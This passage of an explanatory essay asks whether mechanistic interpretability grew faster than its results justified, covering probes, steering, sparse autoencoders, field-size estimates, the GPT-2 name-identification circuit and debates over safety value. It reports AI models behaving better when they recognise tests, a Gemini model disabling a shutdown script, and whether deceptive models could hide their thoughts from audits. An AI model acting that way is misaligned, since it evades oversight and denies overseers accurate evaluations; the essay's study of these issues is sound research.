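# Did mechanistic interpretability become mainstream faster than its results justified?

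## What the claim says and what would count as a result

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computation inside it. The field exists because nobody writes the procedure a language model follows when it translates a sentence or refuses a request. Developers choose a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good, but they don't know how the finished network produces those outputs. Chris Olah coined the field's name, which first appeared in public in a series of posts that OpenAI researchers began in 2020, according to *Mechanistic?* (2024), Saphra and Wiegreffe's history of the term. In 2021 Olah's team, by then at the AI company Anthropic, compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Many people who joined the field later came from outside machine learning.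 They feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and thought that understanding its internals would lower the risk.

The field grew quickly, and some critics think it grew much faster than it deserved to. In the bluntest critique, a commentary titled *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote that companies and research institutes had put talent and millions of dollars into interpretability over a decade and a half, with "roughly nonexistent" returns. They explained the spending by arguing that the field attracts researchers who like neat, complete explanations, and that the attention it gets depends more on the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers than on its track record.

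There are two claims here. The comparative claim is that people, money and attention grew faster than results. The causal claim is that they grew because the work was tractable, appealing and legible, meaning that outsiders could see that somebody had done something. Either could be true without the other. Funders might have had excellent reasons to back the field and still got disappointing results. Or half the researchers might have joined to advance their careers, and the work might have justified the growth anyway.

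A gap between investment and results doesn't prove the comparative claim by itself, because research is always funded before its results are known. The gap has to persist after the research has had a fair chance to produce results. Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a narrower complaint from inside the field in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), where they explained that they had given one popular technique a lower priority because it "didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's levels of investment". Their complaint compares that technique's usefulness with the investment in it and doesn't address anyone's motives.

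One of the clearest statements of the causal claim is a comment under *a rocket interpretability analogy*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The commenter thought interpretability was popular because researchers there can "do well-scoped projects and have a tight feedback loop". Most other work that might help to align a very capable AI, meaning to make it pursue the goals people intend, offers neither, and the commenter called it "soul grinding". On this account, even researchers who aren't cynical may choose interpretability because it is easier to work on rather than because it is more likely to help.

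### Activations, features, circuits, probes and steering

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. In the sentence "The cat sat down", the token "cat" gets one list at the first layer, another at the second, and so on. Replacing "cat" with "dog" changes these lists but not the network's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

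A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations. "This text is in French" might be one. A single neuron, roughly one position in the list, is the obvious place to look for a feature, but neurons are often hard to interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a survey of the field by Bereska and Gavves (2024), gives the example of a neuron that responds to pictures of both cats and cars. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

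So researchers usually look for a direction, which is a fixed pattern across many activations. In a toy network with only two activations, the direction for French might be (0.6, 0.8). If a French sentence produces the activations (3, 4), its score is the weighted sum 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. If an English sentence produces (4, −3), its score is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−3) = 0. The weighted sum identifies the language, which neither activation could do alone.

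Researchers sometimes use "feature" for both the property and the direction, which causes confusion. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) clears this up with a distinction from the philosophy of mind, in which the property is the content of the representation and the direction is its vehicle. Whether a model represents the user's age is a question about content, while whether it does so in one neuron or across many is a question about the vehicle. Answering one may tell you very little about the other.

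A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable piece of computation. The standard example involves attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. Given the sequence "ABABA", a model will probably predict "B". It can do this with a circuit in which some heads find an earlier "A" and others, called induction heads, attend to the token that came after it.

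A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one labelled property. Suppose a team wants to detect harmful requests. It collects a few thousand requests, labels each as harmful or harmless, runs them through the model and records the activations a₁ to aₙ. The probe then computes

p = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so p can be read as a probability. A weighted sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of 2 gives about 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives about 0.12. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that p is high for the harmful examples and low for the rest. The weights form a direction, like the one for French above. A good probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

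In steering, researchers intervene by adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, or subtracting it, and observe how the behaviour changes. Adding the direction for French might make a model answer an English question in French. One way to get such a direction, which takes little compute, is to run two contrasting prompts through the model and take the difference between their activations.

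The sparse autoencoder (SAE), which also matters a great deal to the dispute, is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

### Three standards of success

"Results" could mean several things, and much of the argument about the field comes from people meaning different ones. Three standards cover most of the ground:

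1. Truth: the researchers found out something true about a network.
2. Usefulness: their method beat the baselines on a downstream task.
3. Consequence: their finding changed a safety decision.

Truth is hard to establish because an explanation can predict every output and still be wrong about the mechanism. In modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. A person would add the numbers and subtract twelve. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a small network that learned to do modular addition with a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves. "It adds and takes the remainder" would match all of that network's answers but misdescribe how it computes them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation behaviourally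 faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model. The explanation is explanatorily faithful, as the truth standard requires, to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer.

In a test of usefulness, a downstream task is one that can be stated and scored without mentioning interpretability, such as flagging harmful requests. A baseline is a method that is simpler or takes fewer resources, which a new method must beat to be worth using. Without a baseline, an impressive score can be meaningless. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that, in badly designed experiments, many early probing methods appeared to extract more information from random numbers than from the representations of trained networks.

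Good performance on a task can also be misleading. Nanda and colleagues, who want the field to judge itself by tasks, give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of admissions but miss real strategic deception. They also argue that judging work by tasks doesn't mean giving up on understanding. One of their favourite tasks is to train a hidden goal into a model and ask researchers who don't know the goal to find it.

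Consequence is the most demanding of the three. It requires that the developer would have made a different safety decision without the finding, about, for example, whether to release a model, whether to retrain it, or what to monitor once it is in use. Nanda and colleagues describe a case that comes close. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests dropped to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it did. Anthropic's interpretability researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. That changed what the safety audit could report, but a strict judge would also want to know whether it changed what Anthropic did next.

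An invented example shows how much the standards can differ. Suppose a team finds the circuit by which a chatbot recognises requests for help with breaking into houses. Four attention heads gather the words that signal such a request, and a later layer combines them into a single direction. When the team switches the heads off, the chatbot stops treating these requests as suspect, as the account predicts. The intermediate activations also match the account, so the team has found something true and interesting.

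The team then builds a detector from the circuit, and it catches 85 of every 100 burglary requests. An ordinary linear probe, which took an afternoon to train, catches 92 with the same number of false alarms, so the circuit fails on usefulness. It also fails on consequence, because the company already runs the probe and doesn't change the model, the monitoring or the release date in response to the circuit. A scientist might well still call the circuit a result, while a safety officer with a budget might not, even if they agree on all the facts.

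Conversely, a finding can matter to an audit while explaining very little. Nanda and colleagues write that the researchers in the Sonnet 4.5 case had a "highly incomplete understanding" of what was happening in the model. The method that worked best was a steering direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs, which had taken up far more of the field's effort, did not beat it.

The verdict therefore depends partly on the standard. Someone who asks only that findings be true can count the Fourier transform and the induction heads as results, while someone who asks that they be useful can accept both findings and still count neither. AI Frontiers mixes the two standards in its list of failures. It criticizes saliency maps, pictures meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier, as inaccurate because they barely changed when researchers set layers of the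 network to random values. It criticizes SAEs mainly as not useful, since they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

People in and around the field disagree about which standard the field should be judged by. Williams and colleagues describe the field's primary aim as scientific understanding, with safety as one of the motives. They also doubt that a network has one correct decomposition, and would judge an explanation by how well it serves the purpose at hand. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach other practical goals. They conceded in January 2025 that, by that measure, the field had "considerable distance to cover" on most of its aims.

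Judging results only by whether they are true seems too lenient for a field that drew so many of its people, and millions of dollars in grants, from the movement to prevent AI catastrophes. But requiring results to have had practical consequences seems too harsh, at least for young work, because a finding can go unused for years before somebody needs it. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post against Nanda and colleagues' programme, argues that understanding and intervention can't be scored side by side for long, because "the metric one eats the other". If so, a field that judged itself only by performance on tasks would stop producing knowledge that tasks don't measure.

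### What the name covers

The verdict also depends on what belongs to the field. In the narrow sense, mechanistic interpretability means reverse-engineering a network by taking it apart, describing what each part does and testing the description. Bereska and Gavves set the goal as a complete specification of the network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept an explanation only if it is about the model itself, refers to things present in it, traces causes step by step and could turn out to be false. Some researchers also require the whole causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that the account of induction heads would fail that test because it doesn't explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern.

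In the broad sense, "mechanistic interpretability" covers any use of a model's internals, including probes and steering that don't explain the mechanism. Saphra and Wiegreffe also found cultural uses of the term. Some people apply it to any work by a particular research community, and others to all interpretability research.

Which failures and successes count as the field's own depends on which of these senses is used. In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott count saliency maps among the failures of mechanistic interpretability, but Olah coined the name to distinguish circuit research from such methods. They recommend representation engineering, which reads and alters patterns of activity across many neurons, as the alternative to the mechanistic approach, while Sharkey and colleagues treat such work as part of the field. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 is a success for mechanistic interpretability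 only in the broad sense. Nanda and colleagues described that work as "not being mech interp", though they thought mechanistic interpretability researchers were the best people to do it.

A fair comparison has to use the same sense of "mechanistic interpretability" for the effort and for the results. Counting everyone in the community as effort but only reverse-engineering as a result makes the field look worse than it is, while counting only the reverse-engineers' effort but crediting the field with every useful probe makes it look better. Applying one sense consistently is getting harder because teams are changing what they work on. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed at a full understanding of neural networks, but Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year it has shifted substantially towards work likely to affect safety immediately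 or within 18 months. Nanda and colleagues said that their own new programme was not really mechanistic interpretability, and that they didn't much mind what anyone called their team.

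## How fast the field grew, and the explanations offered

People who have estimated the field's size agree that it grew fast, though most of their figures are guesses and they meant different things by "mechanistic interpretability." In 2025 the podcast host Robert Wiblin said the field had gone from a handful of researchers five years earlier to hundreds.

### Counting the researchers

Olah and four colleagues estimated in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024) that the field had perhaps 50 full-time positions. Anthropic's team held 17 of them and had hired ten people during 2023. A team that hires this actively should know roughly how many jobs there are. But the estimate appeared in a recruitment notice, and it covered only full-time positions, so it may have left out doctoral students who worked on circuits every day.

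Fifteen months later Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, told Wiblin that the field had "fairly recently" grown to a couple of hundred people. That is about four times Anthropic's figure, but part of the difference is probably students and part-timers who were already in the field, because Anthropic counted positions rather than people.

An annual survey of AI safety research estimates how many people work on each research agenda, in full-time equivalents. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* estimated 100 or more for a catch-all entry on reverse-engineering models and 10 to 50 for SAEs. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimated 100 to 200 for reverse engineering and 50 to 100 for sparse coding, which is mostly SAE work. If these estimates are right, SAE research grew in the same year that Nanda's team decided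 it deserved less effort.

I distrust these headcount estimates because the reviewers themselves warn that they are specialists in almost none of these agendas. They spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025. Both SAE estimates would be correct if exactly 50 people worked on SAEs in each year. The same person can also appear under several entries, so adding them up would not give the total number of people. The estimate for "iterative alignment", which means training a model towards better outputs, fell from "1000+" to ">500" in a year, though presumably half of those people had not left.

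Counts of publications have similar problems. The survey linked to about 200 items in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Arb Research explains the increase by saying, "We looked harder and the field has grown." The totals don't separate these two effects. For 2025 the survey lists 33 outputs under reverse engineering and 44 under sparse coding, but these are only a selection of the year's papers. The reviewers used language models to help sort the links, and a commenter from AE Studio complained that the company's entry listed titles that did not exist.

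Surveys like this also favor legible research, which matters for the causal claim. Arb Research admits that its survey mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning things that somebody can already write a paper about. If interpretability is as legible as its critics say, a survey of public outputs will overstate its size relative to other safety research.

Figures for training and for companies are less complete. Nanda said that he takes on about eight new researchers every six months through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with mentors. That is about 16 people a year under one mentor, in a field that had perhaps 50 full-time jobs in 2024. His figure doesn't show what share of the programme's places went to interpretability. Goodfire, an interpretability company that started in 2024, had 29 staff in 2025, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*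 (2025). Anthropic's whole interpretability team was smaller than that in April 2024. Such headcounts are rough, because the analyst estimated them from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and a company's staff may include people who do no research.

### Interpretability's share of safety research

AI safety as a whole was also growing, so interpretability would probably have gained people even if nobody had come to prefer it. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical AI safety had about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 and 600 in 2025, with a fitted growth rate of 21% a year since 2010. Arb Research gives about 20%. At 21% a year, a field grows by a factor of 1.21⁵ ≈ 2.6 in five years. If interpretability had only kept pace, its couple of hundred people in 2025 would imply nearly 80 in 2020, far more than the handful it had. So it seems to have outgrown the rest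 of AI safety.

Going by the categories the analysis gives each organisation, interpretability organisations had roughly a fifth of the staff at active technical safety organisations, or 122 of 604 full-time equivalents. Their share was higher among organisations that began in 2023 or later, at 65 of 243 people (27%), than among older ones that survived, at 57 of 361 (16%). Nearly all of this difference comes from organisations that began in 2024, where 57 of 83 people were at interpretability organisations, including 29 at Goodfire.

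These shares could easily be wrong. The analysis classes all 40 people it counts at Anthropic as working on interpretability, though the company also had safety teams in areas such as evaluation and control. It classes none of the 45 at Google DeepMind and OpenAI that way, though both had interpretability teams. Taking Anthropic out of the interpretability category would cut the field's share to 14%. The analysis also assumes that each organisation has always had its present number of staff, so it counts 40 people at Anthropic from 2021 onwards and can't show when teams grew. One commenter, noticing that the analyst kept revising past totals upwards, suggested that the true number of safety researchers might be 50 to 100% higher.

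The share also depends on what counts as safety research. These are some of Arb Research's estimates for 2025:

| Agenda | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | more than 500 |
| Reverse engineering | 100–200 |
| Red-teaming (deliberately provoking bad behaviour) | 100 or more |
| Synthetic data for alignment | 50–150 |
| Sparse coding | 50–100 |
| Monitoring concepts inside a model | 50–100 |
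| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 10–50 |
| Using weaker models to supervise stronger ones | 2–20 |

AI companies do iterative alignment anyway, to make their products behave as intended. If it is not counted as safety research, reverse engineering ranks at or near the top of the list, and the critics are right that interpretability became one of the largest areas of AI safety. Interpretability looks like a minority interest when iterative alignment is included.

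### Why people chose it

One reason is that beginners could start easily. Nanda told Wiblin that the research needs unusually little computing power, because researchers study language models that somebody else has trained. Training an SAE can take a lot of computing power, but many people can then use it with little. A newcomer can download an open model, one whose weights the developer has published, and start experimenting without a maths degree. Nanda also thought that interpretability had better teaching materials than newer areas such as AI control, which designs safeguards meant to hold even if a model tries to defeat them. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* includes a list of more than 45 project ideas among the field's outputs for that year, so newcomers didn't need to think of their own.

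The research roughly fits this explanation. Orgad, Barez and colleagues complain in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that much of it uses small models and simplified tasks, such as predicting a single next token. People who choose projects they can finish would produce work like that, but so would researchers in any young science who start with the easy cases.

Low cost can't be the whole explanation, because some other safety research costs even less. Nanda's team investigated why a Gemini model sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, changed the prompt and found that the behavior came from confusion about which instruction took priority. They didn't need to examine the model's activations, and Nanda said that people outside the big companies could easily do the same kind of work. Newcomers who cared only about cost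 should have preferred this work. But models that reason at length in writing arrived only in late 2024, when interpretability was already growing quickly.

Another explanation is that interpretability results are easy to show. According to Orgad and colleagues, reviewers will accept a paper because its method is new, without asking for an application, and may dismiss a practical demonstration as "merely engineering". A researcher who needs publications may then do better to find another circuit than to check whether the last one was useful. At a 2025 workshop on making interpretability actionable, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who thought them insufficiently actionable. That figure is hard to interpret. The workshop presumably attracted people who already cared about practical use, which would make it too low for the field as a whole, but a paper was counted even if only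 one reviewer objected.

The LessWrong commenter attributed the field's popularity to its tight feedback loops, while Orgad and colleagues write that interpretability lacks the clear signals of success that benchmarks give other machine learning researchers. I think both are right, because they mean different signals. A researcher can find out in an afternoon whether switching off an attention head changes the output, but finding out whether that discovery makes anyone safer may take years. The fast feedback keeps people motivated, but they can't use it to judge whether they picked a problem that matters.

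Many researchers also enjoy the work. Nanda called interpretability "a bit of a nerd snipe", a puzzle that clever people find hard to leave alone whether or not it is important, and expected it to be oversubscribed compared with other safety research. He finds its problems "very pretty" himself. In December 2025 his team wrote that they expected curiosity-driven basic science to be "over-represented relative to its value", because many researchers find it the most appealing kind of work. They also noticed a strong bias among interpretability researchers, including themselves, towards fancy and intellectually satisfying techniques.

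Critics can fairly quote these remarks, but they are weaker evidence than they might seem. In the one about over-representation, the team compared curiosity-driven work with practical work, not interpretability with other safety research, and they were reporting an expectation rather than a count. Nanda did make the wider comparison in his comment about oversubscription. But he also told Wiblin that a much larger fraction of AI researchers should work on safety, including interpretability, and that he would personally be much less effective in another field. He advised people with no strong preference to move to a more neglected area. If people do better work on problems they enjoy, then the field's appeal is partly a good reason to choose it.

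Another possible explanation is Chris Olah's reputation, which predates most of the growth. In 2019, when Olah led a team at OpenAI, Evan Hubinger wrote *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* to help others in the safety community think from Olah's perspective. He called this putting on a "Chris Olah hat". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, credits Olah as one of the first to attempt a truly systematic programme for understanding the inner workings of AI models. Personal reputation seems to have mattered in AI safety generally. When Arb Research reorganised its survey in 2025, it described the new list of agendas as "less charisma-based" than before.

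A commenter on the December 2025 post by Nanda's team goes much further, blaming the approach's dominance partly on the community's "genius worship culture" and calling Olah a close friend of the inner circle. The commenter is almost certainly Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the critique in AI Frontiers. The commenter links to that article and mentions having excluded interpretability from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 paper that Hendrycks led. Many readers disagreed, which surprised the commenter. One reply defended the community's attention to exceptional people by arguing that, in many domains, a few people have far more impact than the rest.

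The comment includes no evidence that people joined the field because of Olah. Even if they did, he had earned his reputation with years of well-known work on image networks, and following someone with a good record is a sensible way to choose a field you can't yet judge. It becomes worship if people keep following him once the evidence is against the work, and we can't tell from his early fame whether that happened.

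Besides reputation, the field offered paid jobs at AI companies. In April 2024, Anthropic employed about a third of the field, with 17 of perhaps 50 positions. It expected to keep growing the team substantially into 2025, and it published its hiring plans for people considering a career in interpretability. These jobs gave students a reason to consider the field when choosing a thesis topic. The expense was small for the companies. Arb Research estimates that safety teams of all kinds made up less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI developers.

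Grantmakers paid for much of the rest. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists interpretability's funders as "everyone, roughly", and names AI companies, the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving. It gives the publicly announced amount only as "Millions". The critics say interpretability attracted grants because it is legible. A grantmaker who isn't an expert may find a circuit diagram easier to appreciate than a philosophical argument about agency.

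The claim in AI Frontiers that the field's support depends on Anthropic's leadership and the grantmakers around it is plausible, but it fits poorly with the long list of funders. Many organisations would have had to make the same mistake, which could have happened if they all took advice from the same few people.

### Was it a reasonable bet?

The kinder explanation is that funders and researchers knew the field was unproven and backed it because it might prove extremely valuable. Even a small chance of reliably detecting when an AI is deceiving its developers might justify spending millions of dollars.

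Wiblin summarises the change in Nanda's view as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". Nanda didn't think the expected value of joining the field had fallen substantially. A higher chance of success can make up for a smaller benefit. To use invented numbers, a 5% chance of a benefit worth 100 and a 50% chance of a benefit worth 10 both have an expected value of 5.

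The argument works well for the first few researchers but less well for the two hundredth, who probably adds much less than the fifth did. Interpretability also wasn't the only long shot available. Arb Research estimates that only 1 to 10 full-time equivalents work on "heuristic explanations", a mathematical programme that tries to predict when an unusual input will make a network behave in an extreme way. A funder who cared only about long shots with large payoffs would need to explain why heuristic explanations got so few people when reverse engineering got 100 to 200.

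A decent answer is that few people could do the mathematics and nobody knew how to turn more money into more progress. But that makes tractability a good reason to fund interpretability, since money can only help if somebody can do the work. So the critics need to show that tractability attracted more people and grants than the work's likely results justified.

Better evidence could settle some of this. Grantmakers' records would show what they expected when they made their grants, and whether they turned down proposals that they thought equally valuable but harder to assess. A survey could ask newcomers which agenda they believe would reduce risk the most, and then which one they chose. If many named something else but chose interpretability, that would support the critics, although some might reasonably answer that they were better suited to it. If another area gets good tutorials and cheap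 projects, and newcomers move there without changing their minds about which problems matter most, that would indicate that much of interpretability's growth came from how easy it was to enter.

The insiders' remarks don't rest on evidence of this kind. Nanda spoke from experience, and the comment about genius worship cites no survey or grant record. The annual reviews don't supply such evidence either. The 2024 edition was meant to show funders where money had already gone and how much, but it says that "this proves to be hard", and Arb Research doesn't collate public funding figures.

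Another test would be how researchers responded to bad news, since if they were betting carefully, they would bet less as the odds got worse. The survey's estimates suggest attachment rather than careful betting, because they show SAE research holding steady or growing during 2025, the year Nanda's team gave it a lower priority. But the ranges are very wide, and research projects take months to finish. A team that started training SAEs in January 2025 could easily have still been writing up its results in November, whatever it thought of them by then.

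## 2020 to 2023: early circuit findings and the first objections to their safety value

By 2023, mechanistic interpretability researchers could explain a handful of behaviours, mostly in small networks. They had described neurons in image classifiers that respond to curves, and the waves that a tiny network uses to do modular addition. Nanda's interview that February on the podcast AXRP (2023) covered induction heads and grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly learns the general rule.

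The most detailed finding about a language model was a circuit that a small model used to choose between two names when completing one kind of sentence. A team of five identified the circuit, but they couldn't fully explain how the model did this.

### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, a language model that was already tiny by 2022 standards. They gave it incomplete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". They called the task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of the verb.

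Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The team measured the strength of this preference by the logit difference, the gap between the raw scores the model gives to the two names, which averaged 3.56. In a sentence with that gap, the model makes Mary e^3.56 ≈ 35 times as likely as John.

This comparison ignores every other word. The model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Interpretability in the Wild* is still influential enough that *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task as a test case. Accuracy in the later paper is 79.7%, presumably lower because the right name has to be more likely than every other word.

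GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. To find the ones that matter, Wang and colleagues invented a method called path patching, which works like this:

1. Run the model on the sentence about Mary and John, and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on a sentence with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so the information that the task depends on is missing. Record what each head outputs.
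3. Run the first sentence again, but replace one head's output with its output from the second sentence. Let the change reach the final prediction directly, without passing through other heads.
4. See how much the logit difference changes.

Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. The team then patched again to find which earlier heads influenced those, and worked backwards through the network.

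The circuit has three main steps. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and signal that this name has already occurred. At the end of the sentence, a second group uses this signal to shift a third group's attention away from John. The third group, the name mover heads, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output. To check that these heads copy names, the team calculated what each would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

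The signal is mostly about position, closer to "ignore the fourth word" than to "ignore John", although it also carries some information about the name. Two other heads make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads help the model hedge, which lowers its loss when it is wrong.

"Interpretability in the Wild" (2022) found that switching off all three name mover heads in GPT-2 small at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over the job. Judging a component by the effect of removing it would therefore suggest that the name movers barely matter, even though they do most of the copying in the intact model.

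### Was the explanation complete?

The finished circuit had 26 heads. To test whether these were enough, the team replaced the output of each remaining head with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. They used the average rather than zero because later parts of the network may rely on a head's usual output. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues use the term "faithfulness" for how closely a circuit matches the full model's performance.

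A circuit can score high on faithfulness and still leave out heads that the model uses. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the two heads that push against the right answer, came even closer to the full model's score. So the team also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the model. If the circuit includes everything the model uses, this should affect both in the same way.

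A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million, which is too many to test. When the researchers removed random subsets or whole groups of similar heads, the 26-head circuit still behaved much like the model, while the smaller circuit did visibly worse. They then searched for subsets that would make the circuit and the model differ as much as possible, picking heads one by one. This search found subsets for which the two differed by 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. On this hardest test, the larger circuit did about as badly as the smaller one.

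The circuit also leaves out the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the other main kind of layer in the network. The team left the MLPs running while it tested the heads, and when it switched off every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The 26 heads therefore reach 87% only with the help of layers that nobody had explained. Wang and colleagues also said they didn't understand why the heads in the second group attend where they do. A first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, suggested more complicated behaviour.

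The researchers used the circuit to make a prediction. If the model relies on spotting the repeated name, repeating Mary as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they repeated John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. This is good evidence that the explanation is at least partly true, but weak evidence that it is useful, because, as the team admitted, somebody could have found the same trick without the circuit.

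### Induction heads

Induction heads were discovered earlier and are simpler. In a pattern such as "ABABA", a head in an early layer records at each "B" that the previous token was "A". At the final "A", an induction head uses that record to attend to "B" and raises its score as the next token. This also happens with repeated sequences of random tokens, so the mechanism doesn't depend on grammar or meaning.

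Wang and colleagues also found induction heads in their circuit, but these had a different function. Their output gives later heads the position where the repeated name first occurred, but the team didn't work out how. An auditor who recognises a component in a new model therefore can't assume that it does only what it was already known to do.

### Nanda's reasons to expect safety benefits

None of this makes anyone safer by itself. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022), written in March 2022 while Nanda worked at Anthropic, collected the arguments he had heard for how interpretability might eventually reduce the risk from AI. He listed 20 of these "theories of impact", although he gave the number as 19, and spent one to three hours on the work. A small discussion group rated "a force-multiplier on alignment research" first, auditing models for deception second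 and predicting future systems seventh. Nanda warned readers not to take these ratings seriously, but the top-rated theory depends on the others, since interpretability can only speed up other safety work if it is useful for something.

In the deception scenario, a developer inspects a trained model for signs of deception before releasing it. Nanda thought this might be possible without understanding the whole model, perhaps by identifying the circuits in randomly chosen parts. He reasoned that training gives a model feedback on its outputs but not on how it represents its thoughts, so a deceptive model that passed every behavioural test might still be easy to catch by examining its internals. He wrote that if sophisticated aliens were reading his mind, he would have no clue how to hide deceptive thoughts from their tools. A commenter on Nanda's list argued the reverse, comparing the mind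 readers to five-year-olds who would be easy to hide from.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, raised a different problem in the same comments. He argued that if the audit finds nothing wrong, the developer could have skipped it, and if it finds a deceptive model, the developer holds it back but a less careful competitor releases something just as dangerous. Another commenter added that an audit helps only if the developer understands the fault well enough to fix it, because simply retraining the model may produce the same fault again.

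Shah's dilemma is too simple, because a developer that finds a fault may be able to repair it or warn its competitors. Shah softened the objection in March 2023, when he added that developers who know their rivals audit carefully may feel less pressure to race them. No experiment on a network could settle whether the objection holds, because that depends on what companies do when they find a fault. The relevant evidence would be a record of audits and the decisions that followed, and such a record began only with the safety audits of 2025 and 2026.

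One argument for interpretability is that researchers who understand how abilities form inside a network could forecast what larger networks will do. Nanda gave the example of induction heads, which appear during a sudden change in training. This shows that models may gain abilities rapidly.

### Segerie's objections

The best-known criticism of these theories is Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (August 2023), which rejected most of Nanda's list. Segerie had taught interpretability at AI safety training camps and thought he had sent too many students into it. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, an advanced training programme, were on interpretability. Hackathons on the subject drew about three times as many participants as other technical hackathons. Segerie still wanted some people to work in the field, but he thought the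 proportion doing so was far too high.

His main objection was that some other method works better for almost any practical goal. If Google DeepMind announced that it had caught a language model deceiving people, he wrote, it would probably have done so mostly by prompting the model and reading its answers. He also thought that working directly on coordination was a better way to get developers to coordinate, and that the way to find out whether a model gives harmful advice was to ask it for some.

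This objection is easy to test by giving two teams the same goal, time and money, letting only one of them access the model's internals, and comparing their results. Almost nobody had done so by 2023. In a review of his own post more than a year later, Segerie still couldn't name a mechanistic interpretability technique that beat more classical methods on a realistic task, excluding tasks whose goal was interpretability itself.

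Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought this was the wrong way to judge basic science. In a reply to Segerie, he argued that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. His examples were electricity, whose uses nobody could have listed before knowing what it was, and Galileo, who would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. Segerie answered that this argument "proves too much", since it would defend any research at all, and that the only way to judge a research direction is to examine its particular difficulties. As a criterion, Ngo then suggested looking for deep problems with fascinating phenomena, especially where reality gives rapid feedback.

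Ngo is right that a demand for immediate uses would have ruled out a lot of great science. But his argument is much stronger against closing the field than against shrinking it, and he agreed that, going by Segerie's figures for junior researchers, people were probably giving interpretability too much weight. His criterion of rapid feedback doesn't settle the question either, because it can't show whether a problem is important.

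Shah's defence was more practical. He saw the work as a bet on creating new "affordances", or things people can do with a model, that could later be used to build safety techniques. For example, a tester could find the consideration that determines a model's answer, then change it to see whether the model goes wrong. Like Ngo, he didn't try to plan backwards from such uses to current projects, but he did want more work on downstream tasks, because "if you don't actually understand what's going on, you'll fail at the task". He was already losing interest in working out more circuits by hand with the same well-tested techniques.

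### Explanations that come after the fact

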